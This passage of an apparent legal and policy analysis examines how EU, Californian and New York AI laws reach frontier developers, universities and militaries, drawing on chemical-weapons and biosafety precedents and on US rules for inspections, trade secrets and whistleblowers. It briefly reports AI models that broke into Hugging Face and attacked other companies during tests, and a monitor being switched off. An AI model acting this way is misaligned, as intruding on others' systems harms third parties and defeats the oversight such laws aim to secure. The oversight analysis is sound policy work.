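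To tell them apart, Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law, which considers both scale and purpose. Under that law, scientific research involves less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, while product research may use a pilot plant. By analogy, building a small model with a deliberate flaw in order to study the flaw would be science, and finding ways to use training chips more efficiently would be product research. Scale can't settle the matter alone. A run of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP looks more like industrial production than a laboratory experiment, but the particle collider at CERN is also enormous and is plainly scientific, as Pistillo concedes.

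The university consortium can probably rely on the exclusion as long as only scientists use its model. The consortium would probably lose the exclusion if it released the model, even for free, because free supply can count as commercial under the Act and EU product guidance calls for judging non-profits case by case.

Another exclusion covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Pistillo reads this as the period before any use, internal or external, and says it is unclear which activities qualify. OpenAI's tests in July might well have qualified if its staff were not yet using those research models for other work. In that case, the Act did not cover the models when they broke into Hugging Face.

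Military systems are exempt "regardless of the type of entity" that works on them, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. A contractor therefore gets the same exemption as the ministry, provided the system has no civilian use. This treats public and private bodies equally only in that neither has to follow the rules. EU data protection law is stricter. Its national security exemption covers only purely governmental activity, as Vogiatzoglou noted on the legal site Verfassungsblog in 2024, so a private contractor that processes personal data may still have to comply.

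### Revenue and universities in the state laws

Most duties under the California and New York laws begin with training, so a company can't avoid them by keeping its model in-house. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Only the duty to publish a report on a new model depends on releasing it to outsiders. The incident report form also has a field for whether the incident involved internal use.

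The revenue test weakens this considerably. A developer whose revenue, including its affiliates', was $500 million or less in the previous year doesn't have to have a safety framework or send the state any assessment of internal risks. It still has to report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but under both laws only large developers can be fined for breaking these duties.

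Revenue is a poor measure of a frontier developer's resources because it excludes investment. A start-up could raise $5 billion, spend $225 million of it on this training run, sell nothing, and remain a small developer in both California and New York. A company that keeps its model to itself is the most likely to be in this position. The RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it would have covered the start-up, because it counted spending of more than $100 million on training compute. New York dropped that test to match California. California's Department of Technology could help close the gap, since its yearly recommendations should aim for a definition that covers "well-resourced" developers, which surely include a start-up with billions in the bank.

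According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York explicitly exempts academic institutions, while California has no such exemption. New York also exempts its public computing project, Empire AI, by name. California's law plans a public cluster called CalCompute, preferably within the University of California, but exempts neither the cluster nor its users.

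California's rules could be stricter for an ordinary university than for a start-up with the same model. Many large research universities take in well over $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals, which would make them large developers if all of that counts as revenue. If ten universities set up a separate non-profit that none of them controls, their revenue would probably not count towards its total, so it would be a small developer. The law also might not cover state universities, because it applies to a "person" and does not define the word.

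New York's exemption also has odd limits. It covers accredited colleges and universities "in New York State", so it doesn't cover a Massachusetts university that trains part of a model in New York. Even for New York universities, it applies only "to the extent" that they do academic research. Licensing a model to a hospital chain would be hard to describe as academic research. And a company that pays a university to train a model might still count as the developer because it "initiated" the training.

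Some academic institutions opposed the RAISE Act even though it already exempted academic research. Field (2025), in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, reported that a group of technology companies and academic institutions had spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on advertisements against the bill, and that the advertisements may have reached more than two million people. Given the exemption, the universities can't have objected mainly to their own compliance costs. They may have worried about their industrial partners, or expected the exemption to shrink later.

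The American defence ministry falls outside both state laws for other reasons. States generally can't regulate the federal government, New York defines a "person" as a nongovernmental body, and both states exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. California's law also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A secrecy clause in a defence contract could therefore release a private company from a reporting duty. New York's law has no such exception.

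### Funding or possession

American life science has long had both kinds of rule. The NIH Guidelines set safety requirements for work with engineered genetic material. Any institution that takes money from the National Institutes of Health for such work must follow them in all its work of that kind, including projects that someone else pays for. A company that takes no such money may follow the guidelines voluntarily, and some cities require it to, but no general federal law does.

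The Common Rule, which protects people who take part in research, likewise applies mainly to research that federal agencies conduct or pay for. Trials of drugs and medical devices have separate rules, whoever funds them. In 2014 Facebook and Cornell University published an experiment that had altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether the changes affected their moods. Neither institution reviewed the joint project. Cornell's ethics board decided it didn't need to because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes, and Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule.

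Rules based on funding also lead to arguments about who paid for what. When Boston University researchers combined parts of two coronavirus strains in 2022, officials at the federal institute that funded some of their work said the team should have told them beforehand. The university replied that its own money had paid for the experiments and that federal money had only helped to develop the tools, a distinction that made no difference to the virus itself.

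President Trump's order of 5 May 2025 on biological research tried to deal with this gap. It gave the White House science office 180 days to produce a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous gain-of-function research (work that makes a germ more harmful or more transmissible) done without federal funding. The order also asked for draft legislation wherever the government lacked the powers. That request was well founded, because funding conditions can't bind a laboratory that takes no federal money. The deadline of 1 November 2025 passed without a published strategy.

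The select-agent rules, by contrast, apply to anyone who possesses, uses or transfers germs and toxins that the government lists as dangerous, such as anthrax and ricin. Companies, universities and federal laboratories must all register. The FBI screens everyone with access, and inspectors may arrive unannounced. Exemptions depend on the hazard and cover, for instance, weakened strains and small amounts of some toxins.

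The rules on handling anthrax bind the army like everyone else, but they can't ensure that it follows them competently. In 2015 it emerged that Dugway Proving Ground, an army laboratory in Utah, had for about a decade sent live anthrax to dozens of laboratories in the belief that it had killed the spores. The test that decided whether a sample counted as anthrax under the rules was unreliable.

An AI law that followed this approach would bind whoever holds a dangerous set of weights, whereas the state laws bind whoever trained them. Under the state laws, a university, bank or army that copies another organisation's frontier model without modifying it is not a frontier developer, even though the copy is just as capable. A rule based on possession would need a list of dangerous models or a test for recognising them, so regulators would again face the difficulties of measuring capability.

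### How chemical inspections protect secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member states and applies to state and private plants alike. The duties depend on the chemical, the amount and the purpose. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of mustard gas, but manufacturers also use it in inks and dyes. A government must declare any plant that makes, processes or consumes more than a tonne of it in a year, and plants above ten tonnes are open to routine inspection. Because the declaration threshold is well below the inspection threshold, inspectors know about many plants they don't need to visit.

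A routine inspection of such a plant runs roughly as follows:

1. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in The Hague, gives the government at least 48 hours' notice.
2. Plant staff brief the inspectors for up to three hours on the site, its work and its safety rules, and the inspectors settle their plan.
3. Over at most 96 hours, they tour the plant, compare its records and equipment with the declaration, and interview staff. A government representative is present at the interviews.
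4. If they want a sample, plant staff normally take it while they watch, and the inspectors analyse it on site where possible.
5. They discuss preliminary findings with the plant within 24 hours of finishing and write a factual report within ten days. The government may attach comments.

The convention also allows "managed access", set out most fully for challenge inspections, which one government can demand if it suspects another of cheating. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict chemical analysis to whether a listed chemical is present, so that the inspectors don't learn the recipe for a commercial product. It may also let them enter only some buildings, which they choose at random. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is not being used to break the convention.

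Much of this could carry over to AI. An enclave that only reports whether a model passed a test resembles an analysis that only reports whether nerve agent is present. Inspectors could get access to randomly chosen training runs, as they do to rooms. The obligation to offer other evidence is probably the most useful part, because it makes the developer do some of the work of resolving a dispute. If Anthropic hides a model's architecture from an inspector, for instance, it should have to suggest another way to answer the inspector's question.

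METR asks for private interviews, which goes further than the convention does. The convention's strongest tool, the challenge inspection, is untested. No government requested one in the convention's first 25 years, and US law lets the president refuse one that may threaten national security.

The convention makes an allowance for small laboratories but doesn't exempt universities as such. A laboratory may make up to 100 grams a year of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals without declaring it. The allowance doesn't cover research on protection against chemical weapons, which is largely military work. The AI laws in the table, by contrast, are most lenient towards the military.

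The difference exists because members of the convention have given up chemical weapons altogether, so a defence ministry has few legitimate secrets about making them. No comparable group of states has given up military AI, which limits the analogy. Chemicals are also easier to inspect in some respects because, unlike AI models, they can't be sent abroad over a network.

### The case for equal treatment

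The argument for binding everyone can be laid out in four steps:

1. The danger of a model depends on what it can do and how well its holder contains it.
2. An exemption gives people a reason to move dangerous work to wherever the exemption applies.
3. People trust a rule less, and cooperate with it less, when others with the same models don't have to follow it.
4. So the same hazard should bring the same duty and the same check, whoever does the research.

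Models with identical weights have identical abilities, but the danger they pose also depends on how they are used and secured. A model on sale to millions of people gives criminals more opportunities than one that 40 scientists use in a locked building. But a university may have visiting students and an open network, and an army may connect its model to weapons, so public ownership doesn't always make a model safer. A regulator could consider the number of users and the quality of the security directly, and give lighter duties to any owner whose model is hard to misuse.

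The claim about relocation has some support from biology, where institutions have argued over whose money paid for what. For AI the evidence is thin. SB 53 mostly requires documents and reports, and avoiding that paperwork is too small a benefit to justify restructuring a $225 million project. A law that could delay a model by six months would create a much stronger incentive. Exemptions that do little harm today could therefore become attractive as the rules become stricter, and by then their beneficiaries will want to keep them.

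Distrust matters most between countries. If a treaty covered companies but exempted armies, a government that wanted to cheat would move the restricted research to its army, and its rivals know this. Within a country, people accept many unequal rules. Drivers still respect red lights even though ambulances may run them, presumably because they can see the reason and hear the siren. But citizens can't observe how secret military models are used, so they have to take the reason for exempting them on trust.

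### Replies on cost, freedom, secrecy and concentration

Cost is the most common objection. The most basic audit that Brundage and colleagues describe would cost between 0.1% and 0.3% of the price of this training run, but it could take half the budget of a $1 million university project. The objection is strong against a rule that covers small models and weak against one that starts at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Its strength against a rule based on capability falls between the two, because even a laboratory with a harmless model has to pay for a test to prove it. A compute filter would let the smallest projects skip the test.

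Defenders of academic freedom worry that a regulator who can inspect research will end up deciding which research may proceed. Ethics boards, for example, can already hold up harmless surveys for months. The worry is most serious for research on dangerous behaviour. A researcher who trains a model to deceive, to learn how to detect deception, could break a rule that forbids deceptive models. But a university's freedom to ask a question or publish an answer doesn't obviously include freedom to run a capable hacking agent without a sandbox. A law can regulate how researchers contain a model and still let them choose their topics, much as the select-agent rules allow research on anthrax but require labs to keep it locked up.

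Military secrecy is a better reason to change who inspects defence models than to exempt them from the rules. A public report could show an enemy what a model can't do, but someone with a security clearance could still run the tests. The EU also faces a constitutional obstacle, because its treaties leave national security to the member states. The AI Act could hardly have covered defence ministries even if its drafters had wanted it to, so each country would have to pass its own rules.

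Computing is concentrated in a few companies, and few universities could afford to spend $225 million on one model. Exempting universities therefore adds little risk for now. It also benefits them little, since hardly any would be subject to the law without the exemption.

This will change if training keeps getting more efficient. At the rate of improvement that Bucknall and colleagues cite, the same capability would take 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after two years and cost about $28 million, which a consortium could afford. But the consortium's exemption would hardly matter in California or New York by then, because the run would be far below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and neither law would apply to whoever did it. California's legislature seems to have anticipated this, since it noted in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic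 risk and require further legislation.

### Equal duties and equal burdens

Distinguishing equal duties from equal burdens removes much of the disagreement. Two developers have equal duties if each must run the same test on the same kind of model, and equal burdens if complying takes a similar share of their resources. A $450,000 audit takes 0.0045% of a company's $10 billion annual revenue but 0.9% of a laboratory's $50 million budget, so the same duty is 200 times more burdensome for the laboratory.

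A government can narrow that gap without changing the duty. It can pay for the test, lend the laboratory a secure place to run it, publish free software for the paperwork or allow more time for reports that aren't urgent. New York helps a little by charging the costs of its new AI office only to large developers. But both states mostly help smaller developers by removing duties, including the duty to have a safety framework at all, and the FRONTIER Act would also sort developers into tiers by size. Lighter duties for smaller developers are reasonable for paperwork but much harder to defend for containment, because a small laboratory's agent can break into another company's servers as easily as a large one's.

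For a defence ministry the burden is secrecy, which money won't relieve. The ministry could have the same duty to test and contain its model, with a cleared inspector from outside the chain of command. The inspector would report in full to a closed parliamentary committee and publish only that the inspection took place. This would not be strictly equal treatment, because more people could verify the check on a company. But the ministry owes nothing under any of the three laws, so this would still require much more of it than they do.

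## What can the law compel a developer to show, and how must that be protected?

METR reads Anthropic's internal documents because Anthropic agreed to let it. A regulator with legal powers doesn't need a developer's consent, but the law limits what information it can demand and what it may do with it. In the European Union, one statute contains both the powers and the duty of secrecy. In the United States, most of the limits come from constitutional cases about the regulation of junkyards, hotels, pesticides and cigarettes.

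### What the European Commission can demand

In May 2026 the Commission still depended on companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had offered it access to a new cybersecurity model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to access. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 101* give the official text of the main powers.

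Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over the documents the Act obliges it to keep, and any other information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false answer. The article has no exception for trade secrets.

This power helps secure complete disclosure, because an incomplete answer is itself an offence. If the Commission asks a developer to list every model above the threshold that it trained this year, the developer risks a fine for omitting even a harmless one. But the request must help assess compliance, so a developer could contest questions about a purely internal model, which the Act may not cover.

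Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may do so if the developer's answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies the access the Commission can demand, including the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and the ability to change the model's state while it runs. If the evaluation requires it, access can extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging of the tests, so the developer can't collect the secret test questions.

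In theory, the Commission's power to demand weights and source code allows deeper access than any of the voluntary agreements of autumn 2026, because a developer could hardly hide its architecture once the Commission had demanded both.

The Commission may have trouble finding independent experts, because many of the people with the most experience of frontier models have contracts with AI providers. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but the Commission must consider any they had with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. If Apollo's work at OpenAI ends in mid-March 2027, the Commission will have to consider it until at least March 2028. Developers can object to an expert but can't veto one.

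A developer that refuses access, or gives false answers intentionally or through negligence, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For a start-up with billions in investment but no sales, the maximum is €15 million, less than a tenth of the cost of the $225 million training run described earlier. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model, but this would do little to deter a company that never meant to sell it.

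The Commission's powers over people are weaker. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office can inspect premises and interview staff when it investigates certain AI systems, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. Articles 91 and 92 give it neither power when it investigates models. After an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion, the Commission could ask OpenAI in writing what happened to the May warning and fine it for a misleading reply, but it might not be able to question the engineers who received the warning.

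### How the Commission must protect what it sees

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to keep what they learn confidential. They may request only the data they strictly need, and they must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it. The outside experts have the same duties. The European Commission's *Recital 167* lists the interests they must protect, including trade secrets, national security and the integrity of legal proceedings.

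*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes three channels for disclosure: regulators get the most sensitive information in confidence, companies that build on a model get what they need to use it lawfully, and the public gets a summary of the training content. The paper argues that an authority, not the company, must decide case by case whether secrecy is justified. Its main precedent is *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, in which the EU's highest court refused to let a credit-scoring firm use trade secrecy as a blanket reason not to explain a score. That case concerned personal data, so extending it to AI models is an argument by analogy.

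The Commission's procedure for cases that may end in a fine already works much as Margoni and King recommend:

1. The Commission can make a company mark what it considers secret and give reasons for each document.
2. It can also require a redacted version, with a short description of every redaction.
3. If the company doesn't respond, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.
4. If the Commission rejects a claim, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, the company has a week to object. The Commission then decides, with reasons.

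In the July pilot at OpenAI, the researchers couldn't independently disclose that a redaction existed. Having to give reasons for each document should discourage companies from labelling basic product facts as proprietary, a tactic that Oxford Law Blogs (2025) identifies as an obstacle to enforcement.

A developer accused of breaking the Act has a right to see the evidence, which may include another company's secrets. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full documents but can't show them to the developer. A similar arrangement could help with private assessments by letting a developer's outside expert check a damaging result without the developer learning the secret questions.

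These rules don't stop hackers. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models. As with private assessors, it would be safer to run the tests on the developer's computers where possible, with logging off.

### The first binding requests

The Commission first used Article 91 in late August 2026. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. In one, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

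Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. This leaves it unclear which companies had to answer which questions. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of information requests. Both had admitted that their models attacked other companies during tests. Receiving a request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law.

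*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the European Commission's first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. That order is sensible, but it leaves the strongest powers untested until the Commission demands a model's weights and the developer goes to court.

### Inspections without a warrant in the US

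Suppose a model gives surprisingly good advice about viruses, and an American state regulator wants to know why. The regulator orders the developer to hand over the model's training-data mixture, a list of the datasets and each one's share of the training text. The mixture might be 48% web pages, 23% program code, 14% books and scientific papers, and 15% text written by other models. The developer may have spent a great deal on experiments to find those percentages, and a competitor could use them without paying for the experiments.

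The developer might argue that the order is an unreasonable search, which the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids for businesses as well as homes. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand and let the police arrest hoteliers who refused. The Court held that owners must have a chance to challenge such a demand in front of a neutral decision-maker before they face a penalty for refusing.

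A regulator can easily meet that condition by sending a written order and giving the developer, say, 14 days to ask a judge to cancel or narrow it. The judge would check whether the regulator has the authority, the order is specific enough and the information is relevant. The developer would probably lose, because the mixture is relevant to a question about viruses.

An unannounced search of the developer's servers is harder to justify. *New York v. Burger* (1987) allowed police to inspect a junkyard without a warrant because vehicle dismantling was a closely regulated business. Such inspections must serve a substantial public interest and be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must limit their time, place and scope. In *Patel*, the Court noted that it had recognised only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running a junkyard.

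A state could argue that frontier AI belongs on the list because it is dangerous. Developers would reply that the industry is not closely regulated, since the first state laws are barely a year old and mostly require paperwork, and for now they have the better argument. But a state could still make surprise visits with a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court required workplace safety inspectors to get a warrant, but they can get one without telling the company, and they don't need to suspect a particular violation if they choose workplaces by a neutral plan. The unannounced visits that Brundage and colleagues want at their highest level of assurance could work the same way.

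### Trade secrets as property

The developer's next argument would come from the Fifth Amendment, under which the government must pay for private property it takes for public use. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned data that pesticide makers gave the Environmental Protection Agency when they registered their products. The Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it publishes one. The answer depended largely on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data:

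| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No clear promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Secrecy for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After September 1978 | Limited protection, with publication of health and safety data allowed | No |

If a state promises in 2027 to keep training mixtures secret and publishes them in 2029, it could therefore owe developers compensation. A state that announces from the start that it will publish them is less likely to owe it, but still might. Massachusetts required cigarette makers to report the ingredients of each brand and reserved the right to publish them if that might benefit public health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court held that this was a taking, although the companies knew the rule and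 could have stopped selling in the state. The judges in the majority disagreed about the reasoning, and the decision doesn't bind courts in California.

If the regulator keeps the mixture confidential, the developer still has its secret and the state has little to compensate. The order for the mixture would very probably pass this test, provided that the law forbids publishing the percentages, which would destroy the secret, and the regulator can keep them safe.

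### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Ohio disciplined a lawyer whose advertisement promised that clients who lost would pay no fees but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed the state to require that disclosure, holding that a state may make advertisers include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

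The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reached the opposite result in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court found that these reports probably forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects, and that this part of the law probably failed the strictest constitutional test.

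The percentages in the mixture are facts, so requiring a developer to disclose them is closer to *Zauderer*. But if the regulator asked what share of the training text was "extremist", the developer would have to decide what counts as extremism, and the order would look more like the one in *X Corp.* Measurable questions are therefore safer under the Constitution, and their answers are easier to verify. Confidentiality also helps, since companies routinely file factual reports with regulators and courts rarely see a free-speech problem in them. But the exact limit is unsettled, and a demand for opinions may be unconstitutional even if the answers are kept confidential.

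### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, already requires developers that offer generative AI to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the law's twelve topics, which include who owns the datasets, roughly how many data points they hold, whether they contain personal information or copyrighted work, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The topics don't include each dataset's share of the training text, so a developer could keep the 48% and 23% in the example secret.

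xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued over California's AI training data law on 29 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. The company claimed that the law takes its trade secrets, compels it to speak and is too vague. In its motion to suspend the law, xAI made the first two claims only about the law's effect on itself, so winning on trade secrets would not necessarily free other developers from the law.

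On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal declined to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's case against it continues. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, he accepted that training data could in theory be a trade secret but found that xAI hadn't shown its data or methods to be more sensitive than its competitors'. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of "generalizations and hypotheticals". A company in xAI's position must describe its secret to prove the harm, but courts can take such evidence under seal.

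xAI's trade-secret claim looks weak for other reasons too. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. A developer can say that it filters its data without saying how. He thinks a court would weigh xAI's losses, the public purpose of the law and what xAI could reasonably have expected when it developed its methods. Since the industry was new, xAI could hardly have counted on never having to disclose anything. He concedes that the value to consumers is less obvious than with food ingredients, and that confidential disclosure to regulators might serve some of the same purposes. By that reasoning, the confidential order for the mixture has a firmer legal basis than AB 2013, even though it demands more.

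The ruling gives California only limited support on free speech. Bernal was inclined to think that AB 2013 would satisfy *Zauderer*, but he noted that the Supreme Court has rarely used that test outside misleading advertising. He applied a stricter test, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. He found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of eventually winning under this test, but not a likelihood.

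xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The judges seemed sceptical of its case at a hearing on 18 November and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, and a draft federal law that Saxena (2026) describes in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* would pre-empt AB 2013 anyway.

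The court's reasoning may matter more than its decision. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that if the court applied the strictest free-speech test, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A ruling about trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage. Hattingh expects the two safety laws to be more secure because they aim to prevent mass deaths and exempt trade secrets. LawAI, which published his analysis, describes such exemptions as a safety valve against claims for compensation. But the exemptions also let a developer remove the information an outsider would need to check its claims.

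Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, defend AB 2013 as the equivalent of an ingredient label and write that it doesn't require developers to disclose trade secrets. The court has to decide that second point, because the law contains no exemption for trade secrets. The label comparison is fair, but people can trust a food label partly because a laboratory can test the food, and AB 2013 sets up no inspection of the datasets behind a summary. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether a model was trained on her drawings. She may learn the name of a dataset and when the developer collected it, but the law doesn't entitle her to search it. Margoni and King make a similar complaint about the EU's template for training summaries, which they fear will produce "formal transparency without functional verifiability".

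### When assessors read personal data

An assessor has to open some of the datasets to check the mixture, and may have to read users' conversations to check a monitor. The datasets and the conversations both contain personal data.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even reading personal data counts as processing it, so the assessor needs a legal basis. If a statute requires the audit, that obligation can provide one. For a voluntary assessment, the usual basis would be "legitimate interests", which requires weighing the purpose of the work against its effect on the people concerned. For data about health, religion, politics or sex life, which people often mention to chatbots, the assessor also needs a specific exception, such as explicit consent or a law that permits the reading for reasons of substantial public interest. A voluntary assessor may therefore have no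 lawful way to read Europeans' raw conversations in bulk unless a legislature creates one.

The GDPR also fits badly with independent assessment. It distinguishes a controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, who may use the data only on the controller's instructions. An independent assessor is supposed to choose its own questions, so it will more likely be a controller, with its own duties and its own liability if data leaks. Developers may find it simpler to hire an assessor as a processor, but the assessor would then have to follow the developer's instructions on how to use the data.

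Other duties under the GDPR affect how assessors work but don't prevent the work. Assessors must see no more data than they need, keep it secure and usually tell people that their data is being used. Counting sessions, running searches and reading a small sample with the names removed all help limit what assessors see. Removing names doesn't always make a conversation anonymous, because someone who describes a rare illness and a small village may still be easy to identify.

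The US has no general federal data-protection law, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks the promises in its privacy policy. Before a developer lets outside assessors read conversations, it should therefore say in its policy that they may do so.

### A precedent from social media

Researchers who study social media already have a legal route to companies' internal data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms and search engines, and the detailed procedure has applied since 29 October 2025:

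1. A researcher applies to the national regulator, often Ireland's, because many platforms have their European base there. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the funding and show that the data will be secure.
2. The regulator checks that the project concerns systemic risks in the EU and needs the data. If so, it sends the platform a reasoned request.
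3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then propose another way to provide what the researcher needs.
4. The regulator decides and sets the conditions, which may include working in a secure environment. The researcher has to publish the results free of charge.

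The platform doesn't choose the researcher or the question, whereas OpenAI has a say in both under its agreements with outside assessors. The regulator also decides disputes over trade secrets, as Margoni and King would want. A platform that objects has to offer an alternative, much like the host of a chemical weapons inspection.

The Commission enforces this system with fines. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing the access to public data that the same article guarantees researchers.

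The procedure would need stronger security before anyone used it for frontier models, because leaked weights can do more harm than leaked posts. Limiting access to research organisations would also exclude commercial evaluators and security firms. The vetting and deadlines could carry over with few changes.

### Obstacles that depend on who is asking

The remaining obstacles mostly block particular people or documents. The table separates what each one bars from what it only makes more complicated.

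| Obstacle | What it can bar | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| **Public-records requests** | Nothing, but they can expose a regulator's files | A law can exempt the files, as SB 53 does for incident reports and summaries of internal risk |
| **Legal privilege** | Reading a company's confidential exchanges with its lawyers | Asking for the underlying facts, such as logs and messages between engineers |
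| **Non-disclosure agreements** | Voluntary disclosure to a private assessor, for example of a licensed dataset | A legal order, which usually overrides the contract, or permission from the other party |
| **Export controls** | Showing controlled technology to some foreign assessors | A licence, or an assessor with another nationality |
| **Classified tests** | Showing the questions or results to anyone without a security clearance | A cleared assessor who publishes only the conclusion |

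Public-records laws also let outsiders request a state university's own documents. Before a university agrees to keep an assessor's test questions secret, it should check whether the law allows that.

Privilege is the easiest of these to abuse. A company can ask its lawyers to commission an incident investigation and then argue that the report is confidential legal advice. If it voluntarily shows the report to an assessor, it may lose that protection in later lawsuits, so even an honest company has a reason to refuse. US courts don't always accept a claim of privilege. In 2020 a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report on a data breach, largely because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit.

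Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even inside the United States. In January 2025 the government announced controls on the weights of the most capable closed models, but it said in May that it would not enforce them. If such controls returned, a British or French assessor might need a licence for white-box work that an American colleague could start immediately.

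Classification comes closest to preventing outsiders from verifying a test. American law treats information on how to design nuclear weapons as secret even if a private company produces it. To check a claim that a model gives no useful help with such a design, an outsider would need access to both the model and the secret information. The government can test the model and announce a result, but the public then has to trust the government instead of the developer.

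### Employees who report problems

Legal protection for whistleblowers depends heavily on whom they tell. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't list private assessors such as METR. Because an employee may tell an official "directly or indirectly", the Act arguably covers passing a secret to METR for delivery to a regulator, but relying on that would be risky. The immunity also doesn't cover reporting a danger that involves no suspected violation of law.

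SB 53 fills part of this gap. It bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. These employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and brief their directors on the reports every quarter.

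The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It probably would not have covered the staff who dealt with OpenAI's server outage in July. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report suspected violations to the government. New York's general law also covers contractors and reports of substantial dangers to public safety, but again only for reports to a supervisor or a public body.

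An engineer who tells the attorney general that a monitor was switched off can therefore have strong protection, but may have none for telling Apollo or METR the same thing. The two researchers who believe OpenAI fired them over their contacts with outside evaluators were in the less protected position. It may also be better to tell an assessor, because the assessor may already have the logs and understand them.

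The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, lets a company have an outside body run its internal reporting channel. A developer could appoint its embedded assessor to that role, and employees who reported a breach to the assessor would then have the same protection as if they had told the company. In the US, a developer could promise in writing not to punish staff for speaking to its assessors. A legislature could also extend whistleblower protection to reports made to assessors, but it would have to decide which assessors qualify.

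## Who should do the checking, and who should pay for it?

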